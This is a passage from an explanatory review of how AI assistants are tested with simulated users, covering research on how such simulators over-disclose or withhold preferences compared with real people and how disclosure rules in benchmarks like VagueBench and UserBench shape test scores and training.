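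Even with the same assistant, two users will not get identical questions. If the simulated shopper mentions strawberry in its opening message, a sensible assistant will skip the flavour question. A developer can avoid this by using a fixed script, as in the invented example, or by giving the simulator a real person's conversation up to a given question and comparing only its next reply with the person's. Both methods make the replies easier to compare, but neither shows how a whole conversation would develop.

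### People with a card and people with needs of their own

The participants recruited by Zhou and colleagues played customers from written instructions, which stayed on screen beside the chat. Researchers therefore have the same list of preferences for people and simulators, and can calculate every measure above. But because the participants were acting, they didn't have to remember or work out what they wanted, and had no reason to be embarrassed about it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from pursuing a genuine need.

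This role-play problem could distort the comparison in either direction. People may disclose more than they would about their own lives, because every fact is on screen. But paid participants may want to finish quickly, and so type less than a customer who cares about the result. People will also form almost no preferences during the conversation, because the card specifies them in advance.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) showed 76 people photographs instead of cards and asked them to get an AI image generator to reproduce each one. Participants wrote their own requests and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. They had no wording to copy, but they could still look at the photograph for a complete answer.

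In their simulated tests, the researchers removed a known set of details from a description and measured the percentage that the assistant recovered. They could not do this with people, because participants wrote their own requests and chose which details to leave out. A study with a card can solve this by comparing each opening message with the card and counting whatever the person didn't mention as hidden.

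For *ConvApparel*, a set of conversations about buying clothes, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) asked 897 paid participants to find items such as shoes or outerwear that suited their own preferences, and to take as many turns as they normally would. Nobody had to buy anything, so the stakes were still low. Because the participants had no card listing their preferences, researchers can count the preferences they stated but can't tell which ones they kept to themselves.

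Researchers can also interview each participant, as Barry and colleagues did with patients, and write the simulated user's card from the answers, so that the participant and the simulated user have the same list.

### How far people differ from one another

Interpreting a score of 85.3 requires knowing how closely groups of real people match one another. Zhou and colleagues measured this by having three separate groups of participants carry out the same tasks and comparing the results. The groups averaged 97.9 out of 100 on the four measures of information pattern, but only 87.4 on communication style, which includes politeness and very short replies. A simulator that scored 87 on both would therefore match people about as closely as people match one another on style, but noticeably less closely on information pattern.

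Meshi and colleagues ran a similar check with two random sets of 300 human conversations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between them was close to zero (0.017) for statements of preference. But all of these conversations were with a helpful assistant, and people may differ more when an assistant annoys them.

Individuals can behave differently even when their groups have the same average and the same spread, since both groups can include talkative and reserved people. A simulator has to reproduce that spread as well as the average, or the test won't include the reserved people whose preferences are hardest to elicit.

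### Testing simulators with a good and a bad assistant

A simulator can behave like people with one assistant but not with another. To test for this, Meshi and colleagues built two versions of a clothing recommender. The good version was helpful and searched the catalogue well. They instructed the bad version to subtly misread keywords, ask tangential questions and add irrelevant fun facts, and they made its search worse. The good version handled about four in five tasks. People reported more frustration with the bad version (0.16 against 0.06).

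Three simulated users, all based on Google's Gemini models, then talked to both versions. The first had only a written prompt, the second also saw three similar human conversations at each turn, and the third had additional training on the human conversations. A language model labelled each user turn by its function, including whether the user stated a preference, a constraint or a relevant fact. The table shows how far each simulated user was from people on that label, where 0 would be a perfect match.

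| Simulated user | Good recommender | Bad recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.250 | 0.838 |
| Prompt with example conversations | 0.097 | 0.467 |
| Trained on human conversations | 0.267 | 0.443 |

The prompted simulator was about as close to people as the trained one when the recommender was good, but its pattern of stating preferences barely overlapped with people's when the recommender was bad. A developer who checked a simulator only against a competent assistant would have missed this, which matters because people often build tests to find out which assistants are bad.

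Meshi and colleagues also tested whether the simulators would work for an assistant they had no data about, by repeating the bad-recommender test using only human conversations with the good recommender. The distances were 0.500 with example conversations and 0.243 with training, so both methods still beat the prompted simulator. Oddly, the trained simulator came closer to people with this limited data than with the full set of conversations, so these figures are weak evidence for choosing between the two methods.

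The distances don't show whether the simulators stated too many preferences or too few, and they don't account for whether the recommender had asked. Conversation length may explain part of the gap, since the prompted simulator's number of turns with the bad recommender was even further from people's (0.872). *ConvApparel* is public, so other researchers could label the recommender's questions in the transcripts.

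Meshi and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell human conversations from simulated ones. It was right 99% of the time and gave the simulated conversations an average human-likeness score of 0.004 out of 1. But a much simpler program that used only single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time, so a simulator could disclose its preferences exactly as people do and still fail this test because of its vocabulary.

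### Personal details in logged conversations

Researchers can also study human behaviour in records of people using chatbots for their own purposes. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, selected about 1,000 such conversations from two public collections, covering 16 areas such as travel planning, job applications and health. They summarised each person's task in fewer than 20 words, leaving out personal details, and asked simulated users to carry out the same task.

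The comparison covered eight dimensions. Intent and feedback describe what users ask for and how they react to replies. Emotion, identity and knowledge cover what users feel, what they reveal about themselves and what they seem to know. Length, linguistic style and errors describe the text.

Disclosure falls under the category of identity, which covers a user's demographics, physical condition, relationships, past, plans and beliefs. Simulated users tended to reveal more of this information than real users did, especially about relationships, past events and plans. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six prompted simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102, even though their prompt described people as lazy about typing and likely to split information across turns.

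Liu and colleagues tested three models with a generic user description ("a human user") and with one written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. All three models differed more from real users on identity when given the specific description. GPT-5.2's distance rose from 58.0 to 91.5, GPT-4o-mini's rose by 28 points, and Gemma 3's rose by 31. This is probably because the models work personal facts from the description into the conversation. Instruction cards in elicitation tests also contain personal facts, so they may have a similar effect.

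The seventh simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages. It came closest to real users on identity, with a distance of 22.7, and averaged only 90 words per conversation. The setup helped it, though, because its training data came from one of the two collections that supplied the human conversations, and the researchers made it try again whenever a message fell outside a range of 3 to 25 words.

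These findings concern personal context and don't directly measure hidden preferences. The labeller had a "general preferences" category, but Liu and colleagues added it to catch remarks about the chatbot's replies that the labeller kept misclassifying. A simulated traveller would add to the identity count by mentioning a sister, but not by ruling out spicy food. The simulated users also all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real users had talked to the chatbots in the logs, so some of the extra detail could be a response to different questions.

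### Checking a language model's labels

Both comparisons depend on a language model to label the turns, as will most studies with thousands of conversations. Meshi and colleagues checked their model's labels against participants' own reports of how they had felt. For satisfaction, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.165, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Human observers who read the same conversations did no better (0.155), but their labels agreed much more closely with the model's (0.579). The model was therefore a reasonable substitute for an outside observer, but neither's labels revealed much about a user's private state.

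That is less of a problem for disclosure than for silence. Any observer can find a statement such as "no gluten" in the text, but no labeller can tell from a transcript why a shopper never mentioned pack size.

Liu and colleagues labelled 90 conversations by hand and found 21 errors in the model's 540 identity labels, a rate of 3.9%. A model can have a low error rate but miss many disclosures if users rarely reveal anything. If only 60 of the 540 labels should have recorded a disclosure, the model could miss 20 of them and still have an error rate below 4%. Researchers should also report what percentage of actual disclosures the model found.

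They should report it separately for people and for simulated users. In the invented example, the person only implied that they avoid dairy, while the simulated user stated it outright. A labeller that misses implications would lower the person's cumulative share after two turns from 20% to 0% but leave the simulated user's at 60%, so the gap would grow because of the labeller alone. Human labellers can check for this by reading a sample from each group without being told which is which, although the writing style will often reveal the group.

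A language model can also influence which human conversations enter the comparison. Zhou and colleagues used one to filter out participants who had not played their part properly. It agreed with an author's verdict in 43 of 51 test cases, and most of its mistakes were rejections of acceptable conversations (six of 40). It was instructed to check that participants made a reasonable effort to follow their character's goals and constraints. A terse or forgetful participant could fail that check despite behaving much like a real customer, so the remaining participants may be more orderly than an assistant's actual users.

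## Simulated users that reveal too much too early

A simulated user over-discloses if it reveals more preferences than people do in the same task, or reveals them earlier. Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models playing customers do this, and that it helps create an "easy mode" for the assistants being tested. They measured a clear difference in how often the assistant succeeded, but they offer little evidence that early disclosure caused it.

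### People and simulators on the same tasks

The 165 tasks come from τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles requests to an airline or an online shop. The assistant can search and edit a database and must follow the company's policies. A conversation counts as a success if the database ends in the expected state, for example with the right item returned and the right refund issued.

τ-bench normally has a language model play the customer. Zhou and colleagues put their 451 participants in that role, then the 31 simulators, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the assistant throughout. Most general-purpose models gave it a higher success rate than the 63.6% it achieved with people. The 77.8% mentioned earlier is the highest of 31 results, so a typical simulator inflated the success rate by less than 14 points.

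The table shows how closely some of these simulators matched people. The first two columns are similarity scores, where 100 is a perfect match. The last column is the average gap between success rates with simulated and human customers across five levels of task difficulty, so 0 is a perfect match.

| Customer | Information pattern | Communication style | Gap in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (compared with other people) | 97.9 | 87.4 | 0.081 |
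| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.9 | 51.6 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86.0 | 47.9 | 0.184 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 31.5 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.3 | 60.8 | 0.117 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.2 | 26.4 | 0.081 |
| UserLM-8B | 50.8 | 30.8 | 0.140 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best information pattern score of the 31 simulators, 9 points below the human benchmark, while the best style score, from Qwen3-235B, was almost 27 points below it. These simulators therefore differ from people more in how they write than in how they spread information across turns. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its turns, against 15.3% for people, and only 1% of its turns had three words or fewer, against 29%. Newer models were not reliably closer to the human benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.1 on information pattern, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

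The information scores do not depend much on the assistant. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88.4 and GPT-4o scored 87.3. No people talked to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the human data still come from conversations with GPT-5.2.

As an example of over-disclosure, the study reports that UserLM-8B, a small model trained to write like a user, used 4.8 identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. UserLM-8B is not typical of the general-purpose models that most developers prompt to play users, and its information score was among the lowest.

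The air-purifier return, which took the simulated customer three turns and the person eight, is a weak example too. Both opened almost identically, asking to return the purifier and complaining about how well it worked, and both gave a name and ZIP code only when the assistant asked. The person got the authentication error and then wasn't sure which order it was. The simulated customer, played by GPT-4o, got no error and later confirmed the item, the order number and a PayPal refund in a single message. Only the PayPal request might count as early disclosure, and that depends on whether the assistant had just asked about refunds.

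### The link between early disclosure and success

UserLM-8B lowered the assistant's success rate even though it handed over more information. The other three models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour also lowered it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in following complex instructions. UserLM-8B sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the user. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that the identifier count can rise while the simulated user becomes less helpful. For example, an invented order number would add to the count and mislead the assistant.

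The 27 general-purpose simulators also show almost no correlation (−0.03) between published information scores and success gaps. If information pattern strongly affected success, simulators closer to people on information should also have had success rates closer to the human one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has one of the best information scores but one of the largest success gaps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly 27 points below people on information, yet its success gap is no larger than the one between groups of people.

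This doesn't rule out an effect, because the information score counts words and identifiers instead of preferences and, like the success gap, ignores direction.

The simulated customers were also more polite than real people and complained less, but that cooperation may not always help the assistant. In one airline task, the assistant told a simulated traveller that a reservation was not for the New York to Chicago trip the traveller had described. The traveller apologised, said they were unsure which reservation was right, and asked the assistant to add three bags to that reservation anyway. The person doing the same task kept replying "wrong reservation".

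τ-bench's scoring may also widen the gap. In 70.6% of the conversations it counted as failures, the human participants thought the assistant had succeeded. Some may have been lenient or missed a mistake. Others may have accepted a result that suited them but differed from the expected one, such as a refund by another method. A simulated customer that follows its card closely would accept such results less often, so its conversations would score higher even if it disclosed information at the same pace. The participants were also playing a part, so they had less reason than real customers to insist on every detail.

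An experiment could separate these explanations by changing when a simulated customer reveals its information while keeping its politeness, persistence and loyalty to the card the same. Zhou and colleagues did not run that experiment. Their prompt for gradual disclosure also asked for uncertainty, pushback and frustration. Early disclosure could plausibly account for part of the 14-point difference, but this study doesn't show how much.

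### What users reveal in their first message

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of over-disclosure by tracking what users revealed instead of counting codes. The study started with WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. One language model summarised what each person had wanted, and another split each summary into separate pieces of information. Simulated users received 2,000 of these summaries, each with one to seven pieces, and a judge model recorded which pieces came up in each turn.

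In conversations of up to six turns, real users revealed 56% of the pieces in their first message. Two general-purpose models prompted to act as users, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, revealed 70% to 77%. In a task with five pieces, real users would therefore reveal about three in the first message, and the models nearly four.

The prompted models disclosed information earlier than real users but left more of it out. Across all 2,000 tasks, the six models that Gul and colleagues tested conveyed between 77% and 86% of the information by the end, while real users conveyed 96%. The models also repeated themselves more. Each used a median of at least 77 words per piece of information, compared with 34 for people. An assistant would have an easier start with one of these simulators than with a person, but might never get all the requirements.

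The comparison probably exaggerates how gradually people reveal what they want, because Gul and colleagues removed conversations with only one user message. This excludes people who explained everything at once, got a good answer and left. The summaries also describe what people wanted over the whole conversation, so the simulated user has every requirement from the start. A real person might ask for a cover letter and think about length only after reading the draft, then ask for a shorter one. Some of the information that real users seemed to hold back may therefore have been preferences they had not yet formed.

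The real and simulated users also talked to different assistants, as in the earlier comparison based on chat logs. This matters less for the first message, which the user writes before the assistant replies, so the first-message figures are the clearest sign of front-loading in either study.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found a similar tendency in planning tasks. They collected 2,124 conversations with 146 people and 1,856 with simulated users. Both groups asked for help with travel, recipes, gifts or learning a skill. The people described their habits and tastes in a profile before they began, and the simulated users received profiles written by a language model.

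Simulated users were more likely than people to ask for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. People more often started with part of the problem and built on the answers. Simulated users averaged 178 tokens per turn (a token is a short word or part of a word), compared with 37 for people. Their conversations were similar in number of turns, averaging 3.8 for simulated users and 4.4 for people.

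However, a user can ask for a complete plan without revealing many preferences. "Plan me a five-day trip to Kyoto" says very little about the traveller. The extra length doesn't prove over-disclosure either, because thanks and promises add words without telling the assistant what the user wants. Simulated users gave positive feedback in nearly every conversation and promised to follow the assistant's advice in 96%, while people made such promises in 14%. A language model rated people's questions as slightly more specific on average, at 3.70 out of 5 compared with 3.50 for simulated users.

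In the skill-learning task, simulated users asked more specific questions than real people did (3.83 against 3.61). Wang and colleagues suggest that people struggled to be specific about a skill they hadn't learned yet. A language model asked to play a beginner has already been trained on the subject, so it can name topics and techniques that a real beginner has never heard of.

The simulated users in this study were all GPT models and talked only to GPT assistants, while people also talked to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues checked whether people behaved differently with GPT and found that their main comparisons held. The study supports the general picture that simulated users write long, ambitious messages, but it doesn't measure how many preferences those messages contained.

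### The effect of training as an assistant

Most simulated users are assistant models told to play a user. Companies train these models to give clear and complete answers, so they may treat the preferences on their card as points to get across. A real person buying protein powder will often type a few words and see what comes back.

Gul and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small assistant model from Meta, on messages from real users. Before that training, the model used a median of 190 words per piece of information when prompted to act as a user. Afterwards it used 54, and it didn't front-load the way the prompted models did. The first-message figures for prompted models come from GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so they aren't an exact before-and-after comparison for Llama.

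A simulated user can disclose information slowly without leaving much of it out. The retrained model conveyed only 80% of the information by the end of the conversation, and UserLM-8B, which also learned from real users' messages, conveyed 68%. The retrained model might therefore have disclosed less early on simply because it was worse at following its instructions. But Gul and colleagues then trained their model a second time, with rewards for conveying the task and for resembling real users. The result, UserLM-2.0, conveyed 90% by the end and still front-loaded less than the prompted models.

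In one study, UserLM-8B produced nearly twice as many identifiers per turn as people did on τ-bench, but in the other it left out about a third of the information in the WildChat tasks. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and prompts were different, but they show why a high identifier count is poor evidence that a simulator reveals its preferences.

Developers can also encourage over-disclosure by accident. Gul and colleagues point out that a simulator rewarded only for conveying the whole task can earn the maximum reward by putting everything into its first message. A test builder who tries several prompts and keeps the one that most reliably conveys every preference would favour the same behaviour.

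### The whole card in view

Each time a typical simulated user writes a message, the model receives the entire card and the conversation so far. A real person who wants strawberry powder may not be thinking about flavour when they open the chat, but the model has the strawberry preference in its input from the start. To avoid revealing it too early, the model has to use the card to decide what to say while leaving most of it out.

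A simulated user can't reveal a preference that isn't in its prompt. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) therefore uses a script that divides the task into fragments and keeps those meant for later turns out of the prompt until then.

Seeing the card early makes front-loading possible, but training affects how likely it is. Both versions of the model that Gul and colleagues trained received the task summary from the start, as the prompted models did, yet spread its contents over more turns. The amount of personal detail on the card may also matter, as it did in the earlier chat-log comparison.

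### Knowing what the character should not know

Some entries on a card are harder for the model to handle because the character should not know them yet. To play a shopper with no view on pack size, the model has to write as if it did not know the answer is 19 servings.

People also find it hard to set aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests language models for this difficulty using characters from games. One scene has two mechanics discussing, in Spanish, a mirror that somebody has hidden in the warehouse. The character standing nearby doesn't know the language. If a companion then wants to hear what the conversation was about, the model playing that character has to reply as if it hadn't understood, even though it can read Spanish.

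Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. To cancel out lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the percentage of replies that named the twin's fact from the percentage that named the scene's own fact. Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points when the character couldn't understand the speech and 72 points when the character couldn't hear it.

Misunderstanding the rules explains little of this. When Zhang asked the models separately whether the character could understand the speech, 10 of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. In those correctly answered scenes, the characters used the forbidden information just as often. They also used it when the companion didn't ask for it. The figure was 82 points when the companion asked what the mechanics had said, and 53 when it asked only whether the character had caught it. A simulated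 shopper with the same weakness might mention the 19-serving pack when the assistant asks only whether the shopper has bought protein powder before.

Stronger models did much better. Five of the six proprietary models stayed at or below 9 points in the main tests. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 26 points in the language test, which fell to 3 when it reasoned for longer before replying. But small changes to the prompt could make a model reveal too much. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information. Two developers using the same model and disclosure rule could therefore get simulated users that behave very differently, just because one formats the card as a list and the other as a table.

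When Zhang gave the models only what the character could observe, the leaks stopped, which supports the idea that models leak only information they can see. However, the models were playing game characters, and the forbidden facts were about the world around those characters. Most entries on a shopper's card are things the shopper knows and may eventually say, so these percentages don't predict how often a simulated user will reveal its budget early. The percentages are more relevant to triggered preferences such as the pack size.

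In an older experiment, Zhou, Su and colleagues (*Is this the real life?*, 2024) had GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B act out scenes in which each character has a private goal, such as buying a $100 chair for $80. In the realistic version, separate models played the two characters and each saw only its own goal and secrets. Two other versions deliberately gave the models too much information. In one, a single model wrote both parts. In the other, separate models played the characters but could read each other's goals and secrets.

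GPT-4 then scored how well the characters achieved their goals, and both versions with shared information scored higher overall. Reading the other character's information helped a lot when two characters had to find a mutual friend. It helped less reliably in bargaining, where only the single-author version always ended in a deal.

This result suggests that having one model write both sides of an elicitation test is risky, because the "assistant" could satisfy preferences that the "user" never mentioned. Most of the tests described so far generate the two sides separately. Zhou, Su and colleagues also scored achieved goals rather than disclosures, and their models are now several generations old, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a separate simulated user will reveal too much.

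More recent work suggests that simulators' excess knowledge isn't limited to secrets in the prompt. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, argue that simulators often display knowledge and reasoning far beyond their character's, and that developers should limit what a simulator can process instead of just telling it to act like a child. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) says that models without assistant training also struggle to "unknow" things. Assistant training therefore can't be the only cause of excess knowledge, even if it explains much of the front-loading.

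Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found a related effect when an assistant endorsed a user's claim that a language-model judge considered wrong. Real users objected 12% of the time, while the simulated user, played by GPT-6 Luna, objected 58% of the time. In one example, a real user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulated user started correcting the claim it was meant to believe.

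An instruction to use only what the user had shown reduced these objections, but made almost no difference when the assistant had challenged the user and the judge thought the assistant was wrong. Huang notes that this would not be expected from excess knowledge alone. The study also measured disagreement rather than disclosure, so it supports the curse of knowledge only as a broader tendency in simulated users.

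Simulated users don't always reveal too much. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test of AI legal advice in Chinese civil cases, two experts checked 288 replies from a simulated client across 72 cases for hidden facts that the client did not yet have permission to reveal. Merely mentioning a legal topic rarely drew out these facts. But such a client might also stay quiet when a real one would have recognised the topic and started explaining.

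### Leaked answers in recommendation tests

Researchers found an extreme form of over-disclosure in conversational recommendation, where a system suggests films or products during a chat. Tests often gave the simulated user a target, such as a particular film, and the system succeeded if it recommended that target. If the simulated user mentioned the film's title, the system could succeed just by repeating it.

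Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024) found in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* that simulators based on language models leaked their targets. The target's title could appear in a simulated user's reply, or in the conversation history that the system received before the simulated user had written anything. Both kinds of leak inflated the scores. Improving the simulated user's behaviour would not fix a leak in the history, which is the test builder's mistake.

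A simulated user who names the target film gives away the whole answer, but one who says "no dairy" still leaves thousands of products to choose from. This difference shrinks when the user's card describes one product in detail, as the shopping cards in *ACCORD* do. If the simulated shopper recited its whole card in the opening message, the assistant could probably find the intended product by pasting that message into the search box.

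Yoon, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation*, objected to targets for another reason. They compared earlier tests of this kind to guessing games, in which the user has one answer in mind and the system tries to find it. They also compared how people and language models express opinions about films, though they didn't measure leakage. People sometimes hinted at an opinion, for instance by calling a film suitable for background noise. The models more often praised or criticised a specific aspect, such as the cast or plot, and tended to be more positive. These models are dated (they are from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation), but it is still easier for an assistant to understand direct statements than to work out what "background noise" implies.

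Developers responded to leakage mainly by restricting what the simulated user could say. *A Survey of Large Language Model Empowered Agents for Recommendation and Search* (2025) reports that Zhu and colleagues built a replacement simulator, SimpleUserSim, that controls which information the simulated user discloses. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) still lists leakage among the main challenges for prompted simulators, which may copy titles from the user's history word for word instead of reasoning from the user's tastes.

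Meshi and colleagues gave their human participants no target item to leak. Other developers kept the target item but gave the simulated user stricter rules. *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (2024) tells its simulated user to avoid leaking the target item, answer each question fully and stay on the topic the system has raised. Under those rules, our shopper could not answer a question about flavour with "strawberry, oh and no gluten", as the person in the earlier example did.

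## Simulated users that answer only a matching question

The usual way to stop a simulated user from over-disclosing is to let it reveal a preference only when the assistant asks about it. The simulated user compares the assistant's question with the preferences on its card, reveals any that match, and otherwise gives an empty reply. This prevents front-loading. For example, a simulated shopper cannot mention strawberry in its opening message because the assistant has not yet asked about flavour.

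A narrow definition of a matching question makes the simulated user less forthcoming than a person. Most people who hear "any requirements?" will think of one or two. A simulated user with a hidden preference for gluten-free food might say it has no requirements, because the question didn't mention gluten. This is literal matching, which means withholding a preference unless the question comes close to naming it.

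### The five rules of VagueBench

VagueBench, the test in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, has unusually detailed disclosure rules. Its researchers started with about 100,000 requests to a commercial AI assistant, kept 4,930 that were complete enough to answer, and removed information from them. In one example, the complete request is for a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business meal, at around $120 per person and ideally with a private room, but the assistant sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food".

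The simulated user's card contains five hidden items: the wish for a recommendation, the area, the occasion, the budget and the private room. Each item has trigger words and a ready-made reply. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, plays the user and follows five rules:

1. If the meaning of a question matches an item's trigger words, the simulated user reveals that item. The trigger words for the budget are "budget", "price" and "spending", but "roughly how much do you want to spend?" also works.
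2. If the question matches nothing, the simulated user gives a stock deflection, such as "I'm not sure about that" or "no particular preference".
3. The simulated user never volunteers an item.
4. It reveals each item only once. If the assistant asks again, it repeats the answer or says "I mentioned that earlier", and the assistant gets no further credit.
5. If one question matches several items, it reveals all of them. "Which city and what occasion?" gets two answers in one turn.

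The researchers illustrate the rule against volunteering information with the question "any requirements for your meal?" They consider it related to several of the user's preferences but a precise match only for the occasion. The simulated user therefore answers "business dining" and doesn't mention the budget or the private room. A person arranging a business meal might well have mentioned the room, so the behaviour the researchers present as correct looks like literal matching.

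If an assistant asked about area, occasion, budget and seating in one sentence, a simulated user that answers only matching questions would give all four answers. A person might answer the first two and forget the others. This matching rule therefore favours assistants that list topics over those that ask one open question, although people may find the open question easier to answer.

The trigger words, which a language model wrote when it prepared each card, also affect how broad a question can be and still succeed. In the restaurant example, the model listed ambience and seating as well as private rooms for the last item. If it had listed only private rooms, a question about ambience might have failed.

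In a check of 50 sampled turns, two people and a language model largely agreed on which items each reply had revealed. That check can't show whether the simulated user should have revealed more, and *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* doesn't report how often the simulated user followed its rules.

VagueBench's most striking result is that seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the vague requests. Two people checked 100 of these requests, and each thought that at least 96% called for a question. The simulated user's rules had little influence on this result, because in most conversations the model asked nothing that the user could decline to answer.

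The matching rules matter more once an assistant asks questions. After the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, it asked questions on about 91% of the requests that hid almost everything. In those conversations it learned an average of 0.87 hidden items per question. A different definition of a match could have raised or lowered that figure for the same questions.

### Three questions about the same diet

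To see how much the definition matters, suppose our protein-powder shopper's card lists "no dairy" and "no gluten" as separate entries. After the opening request, the assistant asks one of three questions. A strict rule reveals an entry only if the question names it. A semantic rule works like VagueBench's, with "diet", "allergies" and "food restrictions" as trigger words for both entries. The last column shows how a person might answer.

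| Question | Strict rule | Semantic rule | Plausible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anything else I should know?" | "No particular preference." | "You decide for me." | "I can't really do gluten." |
| "Any dietary needs?" | "No particular preference." | "No dairy and no gluten." | "Plant-based, and no gluten." |
| "Must it be dairy-free?" | "Yes, dairy-free." | "Yes, dairy-free." | "Yes, and gluten-free too." |

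The question about dietary needs is a good one, and it elicits both preferences from the person, who implies the first by saying "plant-based". It also elicits both under the semantic rule. Under the strict rule it elicits neither, and the simulated user tells the assistant that it has no preference, even though the shopper it plays is gluten-sensitive.

The question "Must it be dairy-free?" gets an answer under every rule, but the assistant has to guess the preference before asking about it. An assistant could do well under the strict rule by asking about a long checklist of possible requirements. That would show that it knows what shoppers often want, but not that it can find out what this shopper wants.

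The semantic rule is hardest to apply to "Anything else I should know?" Under the same written rule, one model could treat the question as matching every entry on the card and recite them all, while another could look for a precise match and reveal nothing. People also vary in how they answer this question, and some would say no.

### A traveller who gets tired of waiting

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that is less strict in one respect. Its simulated traveller, played by GPT-4o, has preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, and reveals one when the assistant asks about a relevant aspect. It also volunteers one at random if a set number of turns passes without progress. A real person in an unproductive conversation might also volunteer a preference, but would probably start with the one that mattered most to them.

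The test is harder because the traveller never states a preference directly. A traveller who wants direct flights might say they have a packed schedule and like to minimise transit time. The assistant has to work out the preference from this, so it could elicit a preference but fail to understand it.

The table shows results for five of the 11 assistants that Qian and colleagues tested. For each part of the trip, an assistant scored 1 for choosing the best option, 0.8 for another option that satisfied the traveller's preferences, and 0 for anything else. The last three columns are percentages of all hidden preferences.

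| Assistant | Score | Revealed in total | After a question | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 27% | 24% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 30% | 24% | 6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.307 | 34% | 26% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.210 | 32% | 19% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.180 | 29% | 11% | 18% |

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, learned slightly more of the simulated traveller's preferences than GPT-4o, although its questions drew out less than half as many. The traveller volunteered the rest because the conversation was going badly. An elicitation score based on the total would have rewarded Qwen3-8B for asking poor questions, so tests in which the simulated user can volunteer preferences this way need to count them separately, as Qian and colleagues did.

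The score for the final choice isn't a reliable substitute. When Qian and colleagues let assistants submit several options and counted only the best, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.710, even though the traveller had revealed just 15% of its preferences. They attribute such gains mainly to guessing.

The paper also reports that only 28% of GPT-4o's messages to the traveller successfully asked about a preference, with vague and off-topic messages counted as failures. A real person might have answered a vague question but would have had nothing useful to say to an off-topic one, and the figure doesn't separate the two. The models tested are all from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current assistants, but newer assistants would be scored using the same definition of a successful question.

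### A passive user without trigger words

The passive user in Tsaknakis and colleagues' tests follows a simpler rule. It answers each question truthfully and briefly. GPT-4o simulates this user too.

The assistants succeeded in between 32% and 98% of conversations, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. With three preferences, all four assistants succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. The rule that users answer only a matching question may have contributed to this difference, even though it applied to both topics. A routine question about allergies or existing conditions could match many medical preferences, while shopping may have fewer questions that work for everyone. Tsaknakis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

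A passive user can be fairly generous in what it discloses. In one of the paper's example conversations, the assistant had to summarise a news story about a badly injured dog, and asked whether to focus on the dog's survival or on the resilience of animals in general. The user wanted neither and said it would prefer the medical details, one of its hidden preferences. Under a strict matching rule, it might have picked one of the two options or deflected.

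The simulated user withheld two other preferences about the summary's focus, one about fundraising and one about a similar case in Florida. A person might also have mentioned only the first thing that came to mind.

### Training an assistant on the rule

A disclosure rule can affect what an assistant learns as well as how it scores. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, the researchers trained their assistant with replies from the simulated user. At each point in a conversation, another language model suggested several questions, and the simulated user answered them. The researchers rewarded questions for revealing new items and for leading to better final answers.

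A question that revealed nothing got a reward below the average for that point in the conversation. If the simulated user deflects "any requirements?", training discourages that question, even if people would have given a useful answer. Up to a limit, a question also got a higher reward for revealing several items at once, which encourages the assistant to list topics in one question. An assistant trained this way could learn to ask people compound questions because those worked on the simulated user.

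Training can also spread a rule from one project to another. *UserRL* (2025) includes a travel environment for training assistants, and its simulated user comes from *UserBench* with no new instructions. Any difference between that simulated traveller and real ones is therefore present in both training and testing, so a rising test score wouldn't reveal it.

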